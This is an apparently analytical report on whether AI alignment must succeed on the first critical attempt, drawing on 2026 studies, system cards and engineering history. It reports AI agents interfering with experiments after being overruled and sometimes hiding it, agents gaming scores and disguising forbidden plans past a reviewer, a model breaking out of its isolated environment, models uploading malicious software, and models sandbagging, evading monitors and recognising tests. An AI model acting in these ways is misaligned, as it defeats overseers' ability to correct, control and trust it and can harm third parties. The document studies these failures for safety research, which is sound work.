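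The advice data probably changed something closer to the cause, since the improvement spread to situations unlike those in the data. Kutasov and colleagues also found that gains from a related method, training on documents about the constitution, persisted through later reinforcement learning. They say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

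In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations in newer models from several companies. In one invented scenario, an AI agent at a research lab has objected to a planned experiment on a model, and the project lead has overruled the agent. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and recorded whether the agent interfered.

Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the older tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team whenever they interfered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

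So the repair evidently didn't stop the models from overriding the people they worked for. It's unclear how much the repair helped, because the researchers didn't run the scenario on Claude 4 for comparison. They also adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, working especially with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are a poor guide to which model is safest or how often models would do this in real use.

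### Repairs by automated researchers

Kutasov and colleagues studied one fault in depth. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to repair ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their findings on a forum. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training the model with it. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents saw the scores but never the test questions. The scoring favoured methods that improved results on every test, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

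Scores rose steadily over successive attempts for all ten faults. For each fault, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on another test the agents didn't know about. The researchers then tested their chosen methods with Petri audits, and the repaired models did better for almost every fault, including on versions up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A developer with several different tests therefore has a better chance of rewarding a real repair.

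Comparing results with and without the forum gives a rough measure of how much the agents learned from one another's attempts. On flattery, they closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when they could read each other's results, and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck.

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

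This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. People submitted an idea and never learned how it scored, while the agents could try again after each result. The agents' best score for each fault was also the highest of roughly 150, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but it does suggest how valuable feedback can be. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea, and starting from a human idea gave them no advantage.

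Some agents tried to improve their scores without improving the model. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a test into their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts.

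Repairs may also do damage that the checks miss. The reported methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for general abilities missed these drops because it had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The evidence that the agents removed the causes of misbehaviour is weaker than the evidence that their repairs generalised. The agents judged methods by scores and didn't have to establish why a model misbehaved. The hidden tests and the Petri audits make it unlikely that the repairs only fitted the original questions, but the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Existing tests could also already measure all ten faults.

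Another experiment more closely resembled what a company does before a release. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples, but it had worked towards the same kind of audit that measured its success, so the result is weaker evidence of how the repaired model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

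### Faults reduced before release

Companies sometimes report test results for early and later snapshots of a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of whether the model would continue an attempt to compromise research. An earlier snapshot continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

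The fault had become less common, but it was still more common than in the older models. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions differed from its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The fall from 12% to 7% on the same test doesn't show whether training weakened the cause or only made the behaviour rarer in that setting. Anthropic's risk assessment says that earlier versions of the model concealed what they were doing in rare cases. It puts the overall risk at "very low", but higher than before.

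OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) from earlier rounds of testing, to check that they no longer worked, and then having automated attackers search for new ones. To improve alignment, it changed how it trained the model, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI changed so much at once, this comparison can't show which change helped, or whether any of them removed a cause of the misbehaviour.

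### Faults that the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes some faults that OpenAI found only after it had begun using an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub, in line with the participant instructions for the public benchmark it was working on.

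The existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long tasks, which was one plausible cause. Training the model to retain them better helped it stay aligned for longer. OpenAI also introduced a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

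OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. But these situations had prompted the repair, and the replay tested the monitor as well as the model. After access resumed, the model faced new situations in real work, and OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

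In 2025 Bowman wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. But in 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

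Anthropic identified two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, for example by dismissing signs that the internet was real, and they were too willing to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests, but its audits before release did not show that they could be this severe. Better tests might have caught this, so Bowman's claim still holds in a narrow sense. But Anthropic had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

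It has since built one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, so the tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias on a new test that wasn't used in training. This is some evidence that the repair generalises, even though Anthropic doesn't know what caused the bias.

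## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Developers made all the repairs described so far on systems they could still retrain after a failure. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much of what the developers learned would hold for a system that could kill everyone.

### A matter of degree

This carry-over from survivable attempts to a critical one is called *transfer*. Some lessons should hold for almost any system. When Anthropic found that it had left a set of training data out of a run, it had a reason to check its configuration files more carefully, no matter how capable the next model was. Other lessons, such as the finding that a particular staged scenario looks real to a model, may stop holding as soon as the model changes.

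Suppose a developer starts with a base rate of 10%, and what it learns from twenty survivable attempts raises this to 95%, a gain of 85 percentage points. If a share t of that gain carries over to a critical attempt, the base rate for the critical attempt is:

10% + t × 85%

The tests also have to carry over to the critical system. If that system is better than weaker systems at passing while misaligned, the likelihood ratio will be lower than the 9 in MacDermott's example. The table gives this report's own calculations for ratios of 9 and 2, all with invented inputs.

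| Share of the gain that carries over | Chance that the critical system is aligned, before testing | If it passes and the ratio is still 9 | If it passes and the ratio has fallen to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| 75% | 74% | 96% | 85% |
| 50% | 53% | 91% | 69% |
| 25% | 31% | 80% | 48% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 18% |

All twenty attempts were on weaker systems, so the developer's record is the same in every row, and the developer can't use it to tell which row applies.

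Additional survivable attempts also help less and less. Suppose half the gain carries over, and the developer works until its methods succeed on 99% of weaker systems instead of 95%. The base rate for the critical attempt rises only from 52.5% to 54.5%. If the developer instead got 60% of the original gain to carry over, the base rate would rise to 61%.

### Power, mice and aliens

Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, names several reasons lessons from weaker systems might not carry over. One is the "King Lear problem", after Shakespeare's king, who must decide how much power to give each of his daughters but has seen how they behave only while he rules. People can likewise observe AI systems only while people are in control. An AI system could gain the opportunity to take over without becoming any smarter, if companies and governments put enough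 copies of it in charge of enough of their operations. A developer might therefore have tested the same model that later became dangerous, but never when it had the opportunity to take over.

How much this reduces transfer depends on why the system behaved well. If training gave it good habits, it may keep them when it has more power. If it behaved well because it expected people to catch misbehavior, its record is weak evidence of what it will do when they can't.

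Developers can try to separate these cases by staging an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from extremely hard hacking problems. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was easier to break into but that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that declines to cheat on a hacking problem could still take an opportunity worth much more. OpenAI also warns that the result gives limited evidence about other tasks.

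Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" is that researchers who study weaker systems are like doctors who can experiment only on mice. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that some faults may not exist yet in those systems. Karnofsky's "first contact problem" is that even if systems with human-like abilities turn out to be safe, nobody has any experience with systems far beyond that level.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows that a finding about one model can fail to hold for the next. Four days after writing that AI models often keep cheating on a task even when it is obvious that they are being tested, peralice (2026) reported an exception in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut the cheating rate only from 57% to 53% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34%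 to 7% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 also did well on peralice's wider benchmark, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it cheated when peralice gave it a task from a public coding benchmark with known scoring flaws, so some of its apparent honesty may have come from recognising traps. The size of the effect is uncertain because the work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task.

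### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has risen in the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Astra and Sol redid OpenAI's real coding tasks in the simulation described earlier, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, done by several models.

Staged tests prompt far more suspicion than copies of real work do. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

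OpenAI's next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that inspect the model's internal workings, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has also said that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in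 AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that developers decide how much to trust a clean audit by measuring how good models are at evading detection. A developer could then tell that its audits were becoming less reliable, even without knowing what they were missing.

### Awareness doesn't always flatter the model

Knowing that a model recognises a test isn't enough to determine whether the test overstates or understates how badly the model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in one of OpenAI's tests and in similar real coding work. All six behaved worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA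 detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The test measured whether the models would respect a warning, but they often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified it correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test measured whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their materials. Perhaps they took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

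OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The models' ranking carried over better than their scores, as it did for image classifiers. This is somewhat encouraging for transfer, but the sample was only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The result is also less reassuring for stronger models, which will probably be better at guessing a test's purpose, because a misaligned model that guessed correctly would know how to pass.

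Bad results become harder to interpret too. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the danger is smaller than these figures suggest. But in earlier security incidents, models from another company attacked a real environment after wrongly concluding that parts of it were simulated.

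Researchers can't yet predict from small models how aware larger ones will be that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concludes that this awareness changes predictably with size. The study excluded the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no smooth trend. The researchers scored awareness by how well a probe could detect it in a model's internal activity, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The Qwen models scored 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.75 at 14 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

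### A safeguard that is wearing out

Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this method has become less reliable. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose in a test, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

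Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and saw no sign that it hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Still, a developer who had learned to catch misbehaviour in Sol by reading its reasoning would catch a smaller share of it in Astra.

The change also weakens an argument in Bowman's 2025 essay for Anthropic. He wrote that a system trying to get past every check would face immense obstacles, one being that it would have to do so with little more unwritten reasoning than the models of the time could manage. OpenAI found that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without writing its reasoning down. Testing by the UK institute suggests that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times longer this way. If similar declines continue, OpenAI expects to lose much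 of its confidence that current monitoring can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### The case for gradual progress

Bowman expects systems that can work as well as human researchers to differ from today's in degree rather than in kind, so he finds it plausible that methods similar to today's will align them about as well as current systems. If he is right, developers don't have to go from a weak system to a dangerous one in a single large jump.

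Suppose ten generations separate the weak systems from the critical one, and each generation makes a tenth of the remaining lessons useless. If developers learn nothing along the way, 35% of the original gain survives, and the base rate for the critical attempt is 40%. If they stop at each generation and repair their methods until the base rate is back to 95%, they lose only the last tenth, and the base rate is 87%. This also answers Steve's comparison with ever larger nuclear weapons, because smaller steps help if people find and fix what has stopped working at each one. However, the calculation assumes that the last step is like the others. The King Lear problem is a reason to doubt that, since the last step also gives the system its first real chance to win.

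Recent model generations give mixed evidence on whether lessons carry over across ordinary increases in capability. Astra was much more capable than Sol but did better in several tests that OpenAI built after it finished training Astra. In one test, after a second AI model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, Sol worked around warnings and access restrictions in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra also had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on simulated coding tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement.

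The results for the next two models were less encouraging. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A more capable model can evidently be better or worse aligned than the last one, and developers learned which by testing each one.

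Some evidence also suggests that repairs carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Most of the repairs by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers still worked on somewhat larger models, though these were also too small to pose the danger at issue. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a forum post, argues more generally that when an AI does something people want, more powerful versions usually keep doing it. For example, advanced chatbots can still answer the basic questions that early ones could. This shows that abilities persist, but a more powerful system may stop behaving well even if it is still able to.

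### Catching faults while they are visible

Marks argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. The same could be true of other faults, and evaluation awareness is a partial example. Most of the OpenAI figures above exist because models openly wrote that they might be in a test. peralice found Fable 5.2's sensitivity to tests by adding one sentence to a prompt.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that researchers can still study metagaming directly in current models. Metagaming is reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored, instead of just about the task. Studying it early also lets researchers try out treatments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell thirtyfold after one such treatment, but that the models' greater awareness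 of being tested may explain part of the fall.

The opportunity to learn from weaker systems may not last. OpenAI tracks how metagaming changes during training because a model may stop writing it down in a readable form. If models first become aware of tests, then stop mentioning them, and only later become dangerous, researchers can study them before they reach that last stage. Researchers would need to find treatments that still work after models stop mentioning tests, and check them with a method that doesn't rely on those mentions.

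### Using aligned systems to align the next

Lessons from today's systems may not have to carry over all the way to superintelligence. Bowman's plan is to align systems about as capable as human experts, then use them to automate large parts of safety research and help people align their more capable successors.

Karnofsky suggests that limited AI systems could do similar work. For example, developers might train a system to write the code that a particular person would write, rather than whatever code best achieves a goal. Such a system would have less scope for ambitious plans but might still do a great deal of alignment research. He points out that the same systems could speed up research into more powerful AI, so the plan works only if developers prioritize safety.

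The first results are encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The UK institute also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. But its tests were simulations too, so they can't rule out sabotage by a model that recognises them as simulations.

Even perfectly trustworthy assistants would have to experiment on systems that couldn't kill everyone. More of the same experiments would raise the developer's success rate on weaker systems, but by then that adds little to the odds of success in a critical attempt. The assistants would help more by finding out which lessons carry over and why, perhaps by better understanding how models work inside.

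In a section called "Hitting the Capability Ceiling", Bowman's essay describes where its own strategy may stop working. He expects existing methods to align systems less often once they are substantially better than humans at reasoning, so repeated training and testing might never produce a system that passes. If systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning about AI safety, he thinks a pass would be less trustworthy, because they might evade the tests in ways no human tester could have thought of. In the terms used here, the base rate would fall and the false pass rate would rise. He admits it is hard to tell when systems have reached this point, though capability tests and warning signs from earlier generations would help. He hopes that by then aligned assistants will have given people more options.

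### First flights and the Moon landing

Engineers have a milder version of the same problem whenever they launch a new rocket. Europe's Ariane 5 flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023, in five main versions. Two of the five versions failed outright on their first flights, the original in 1996 and a more powerful one in 2002. Of the 112 flights that were not a version's first, none failed outright and three failed partially.

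Ariane 5 failed in 1996 because a lesson from a weaker rocket didn't carry over. The engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, and one number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the software with the new rocket's planned flight path, and that such a test would have revealed the fault.

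SpaceX had the opposite experience. Its small Falcon 1 failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, but the much larger Falcon 9, which used the same family of engines, reached orbit on its first flight in 2010.

Carlsmith's example of success on the first try is the crewed Moon landing, which NASA reached in stages. Robot landers showed that the Moon's surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. The Saturn V rocket flew twice without a crew, and on the second flight, in April 1968, it shook violently and lost two engines. Engineers traced the faults from the flight data, and in December the next Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon. In 1969 one crew tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and another flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. When Apollo 11 launched that July, the main steps no crew had yet flown were the final descent, the landing and the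 take-off from the Moon.

Practice on the ground helped Apollo 11's flight controllers respond to computer alarms. Shortly before the mission, they called off a simulated landing because of an alarm they should have ignored. They then worked out which alarms were harmless. When a similar alarm sounded during the real descent, they told the crew to continue.

These tests were informative because each flight used nearly the same equipment as the final mission and added only a few new conditions. When something failed, engineers had the data to find out why. A lunar module also works the same way in a rehearsal as in the real mission. AI developers can copy much of this by taking smaller steps between generations, testing the exact model they plan to release and investigating every failure. But they can't count on a capable model to behave the same way in a test as it would after release, and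 the figures on evaluation awareness suggest that this is becoming harder to achieve.

The crew of the closest rehearsal for the Moon landing could also abandon it safely, by firing an engine and returning to the main spacecraft. A developer that tested a system by giving it nearly enough power to take over would have to be sure of being able to take that power back.

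## How required confidence and capability level differ from the number of attempts

The statement that developers must get alignment right on the first try may mean that they have too few attempts, that they need to be very confident before a critical attempt, or that nobody can undo a failure above some level of capability. People often merge these claims, but each can be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

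### Changing one variable at a time

The claim about attempts concerns the allowance, N. The claim about confidence concerns c, the chance of alignment a developer should require before deploying a system. The claim about capability concerns the fatal level, F, which is the lowest capability at which a misaligned system could prevent any further attempts.

The table starts from a company with MacDermott's numbers, a base rate of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 9. The company can make five attempts, will deploy a system that is at least 50% likely to be aligned, and stops if no system passes. Its systems are below the fatal level. Each row, calculated from these numbers, changes only the number of attempts, the required confidence or the capability level.

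| Change | Chance of having a system it will deploy | Chance that this system is aligned | If the system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 50% | People can try again |
| N rises from 5 to 20 | 98% | 50% | People can try again |
| c rises from 50% to 99% | 0% | No system to deploy | No system to deploy |
| F falls below the system's capability | 63% | 50% | Nobody can try again |

Extra attempts make a release more likely, but they don't make the released system more likely to be aligned. Under the stricter standard, the company releases nothing however many attempts it makes, because its test can't raise the chance of alignment above 50%. If misalignment becomes fatal at a lower capability level, the percentages don't change. Under the looser standard, the company still has a 31% chance of releasing a misaligned system, but nobody could correct the mistake.

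The fatal level should affect the standard, though. If a misaligned release would do h times as much harm as an aligned one would do good, releasing a system is better than releasing nothing only if the odds of alignment are above h to 1. If h is 99, the developer needs more than 99% confidence. An irreversible failure makes h very large, so a critical attempt requires a high c, however many attempts came before it.

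### Single attempts that worry nobody

Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical attempt, because a drinker killed by poison can't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. His other example is a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano, which might conceivably trigger an eruption that wipes out humanity. If existing evidence makes this very unlikely, the lack of a second chance needn't be especially worrying.

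Suppose instead that the evidence is unclear and the scientists put the risk at 10%. Going ahead would be far too dangerous. But Carlsmith notes that the outcome may not depend on how skilfully they do the experiment. Perhaps every way of doing it is safe and they don't know that.

He thinks some attempts at alignment may be similar, because a developer's training methods might never produce systems that scheme for power. In that case, the developer lacks knowledge of its methods, and more attempts help only if they provide that knowledge.

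### What 99% confidence requires

A pass multiplies the odds that a system is aligned by the likelihood ratio. To get from a base rate p to confidence c, the developer therefore needs a ratio of:

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

If 10% of candidate systems are aligned, 99% confidence that a system which passes a test is aligned requires aligned systems to pass at least 891 times (99 × 9) as often as misaligned ones. A test that passes 90% of aligned systems and only 0.1% of misaligned ones would meet this requirement. At a given base rate, the number of earlier attempts doesn't affect the calculation, so a first attempt and a twentieth need equally good tests. If earlier failures suggest that alignment is hard, the requirement becomes stricter, and with a base rate of 1% the ratio has to be at least 9,801.

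A developer can also combine weaker tests. The next table assumes that each test has MacDermott's error rates and that the tests err independently.

| Tests a system must pass | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing system is aligned | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 81 | 90% | 11 |
| 3 | 729 | 98.8% | 14 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 99.9% | 15 |

Three tests give just under 99% confidence, and four give more. Extra attempts can't make up for the missing fourth test, but they do make it more likely that a developer will find a system that passes all four. The chance is 29% with five attempts and 74% with twenty.

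The developer can also raise the base rate, for example by making repairs that work. At a base rate of 50%, the tests need a combined ratio of only 99, and at 90% they need 11. If 99% of attempts produced aligned systems, the developer could reach its standard without a test.

Bowman treats the required level of confidence separately from his retry loop, and his essay for Anthropic doesn't specify that level. He argues that, for most levels developers could plausibly reach soon, building many checks will be an easier route than developing a deeper science of alignment. He concedes that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. Someone who thinks a critical attempt requires 99.9% confidence could therefore agree with him about retries and still find his plan inadequate.

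### How many clean trials are enough?

So far, each system's tests have produced a single result. A developer might instead run a finished system many times and count its failures. If the system fails with probability r on each trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − r)^n. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence.

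Medical researchers use the rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in a drug trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of a side effect doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, if a monitor notices only half of an AI system's failures, the developer needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. No number of trials is enough if the system behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

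These trials differ from attempts because all 3,000 have to involve the same system in the same condition, so retraining resets the count. A company that makes twenty attempts and runs 150 trials on each has run 3,000 trials in total, but only 150 on its final system.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is also far from enough if a single failure could be fatal. Suppose a system will have a million opportunities to cause an irreversible disaster, and its developer will accept a total risk of 1%. The failure rate must then be at most about 1 in 100 million, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

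### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Safety engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discussed the standard for civil airliners, which allowed less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

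They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer can be 99% confident only about the next ten. An even chance of another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. Better statistical methods wouldn't solve this, because the observer has too little evidence.

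The observer could start with more confidence if the developer's methods had a good record, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that this helps less than one might expect. If a method has worked n times out of n and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give a 92% chance, and reaching 99% takes 98. The calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is a much more capable AI system.

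Repairs bring diminishing returns here, as in the engineering test programmes described earlier. One command and control system needed almost twelve times as much testing to become almost four times as reliable.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt the assumption that tests err independently. In experiments, separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could make up for another's faults. Reliability improved by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made some similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every version. If alignment tests share blind spots, four tests with a ratio of 9 each might not reach 891 combined.

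Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made it more important to ask whether engineers could trust the tests. AI developers have the same problem if a system can recognise a simulation.

99% confidence in an AI system's alignment may still be achievable. It is a much weaker requirement than one failure in a billion hours, and the two researchers denied having set a numerical limit for all systems. In 2011 they also distinguished the chance that a program has no faults from the failure rate of a program that may have some, and they regarded good development practice as evidence that a program has no faults. Confidence in alignment is closer to confidence that a program has no faults, because it concerns whether a system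 has a bad propensity at all. Developers might therefore reach it by understanding how training shapes a model, without observing millions of hours of good behaviour, but they would need evidence that their understanding is correct.

### What makes a failure fatal

When engineers can't prove that software is reliable enough, they can design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands and had to get the rest of the safety from separate mechanisms. The equivalent for AI is to raise the capability level at which a misaligned system would be fatal.

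The fatal level of capability depends on the world's defences as well as on the system, so it rises if defenders have capable AI systems too. It can also fall while the technology stays the same, for example if governments connect more of their weapons or power stations to AI systems. *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit depends on how well people can defend themselves as well as on the system.

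A higher fatal level also gives developers more survivable attempts. If better defences raise it enough that AI systems reach it 24 months later, developers get six more attempts at four months each, or three at eight months each. Slower capability progress could gain the same time without changing the fatal level.

The six attempts don't by themselves raise confidence in the critical one. If the base rate and the test stay the same, a system that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. The delay may make the critical attempt harder, because the first system to reach the higher fatal level will be more capable than the first to reach the old one, and may be better at evading tests. How much the delay helps depends on what developers learn in those two years.

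### A rule triggered by capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its rules on what a model can do. It defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards would be. The same rules apply whether a model reaches Critical on the company's first attempt or after nineteen rejected candidates, because the thresholds don't depend on the number of failures.

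"Critical" means something different in OpenAI's framework than it does in "critical attempt". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could do that much harm and still leave people able to try again. But irreversibility is part of one criterion for which dangers the framework covers, which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

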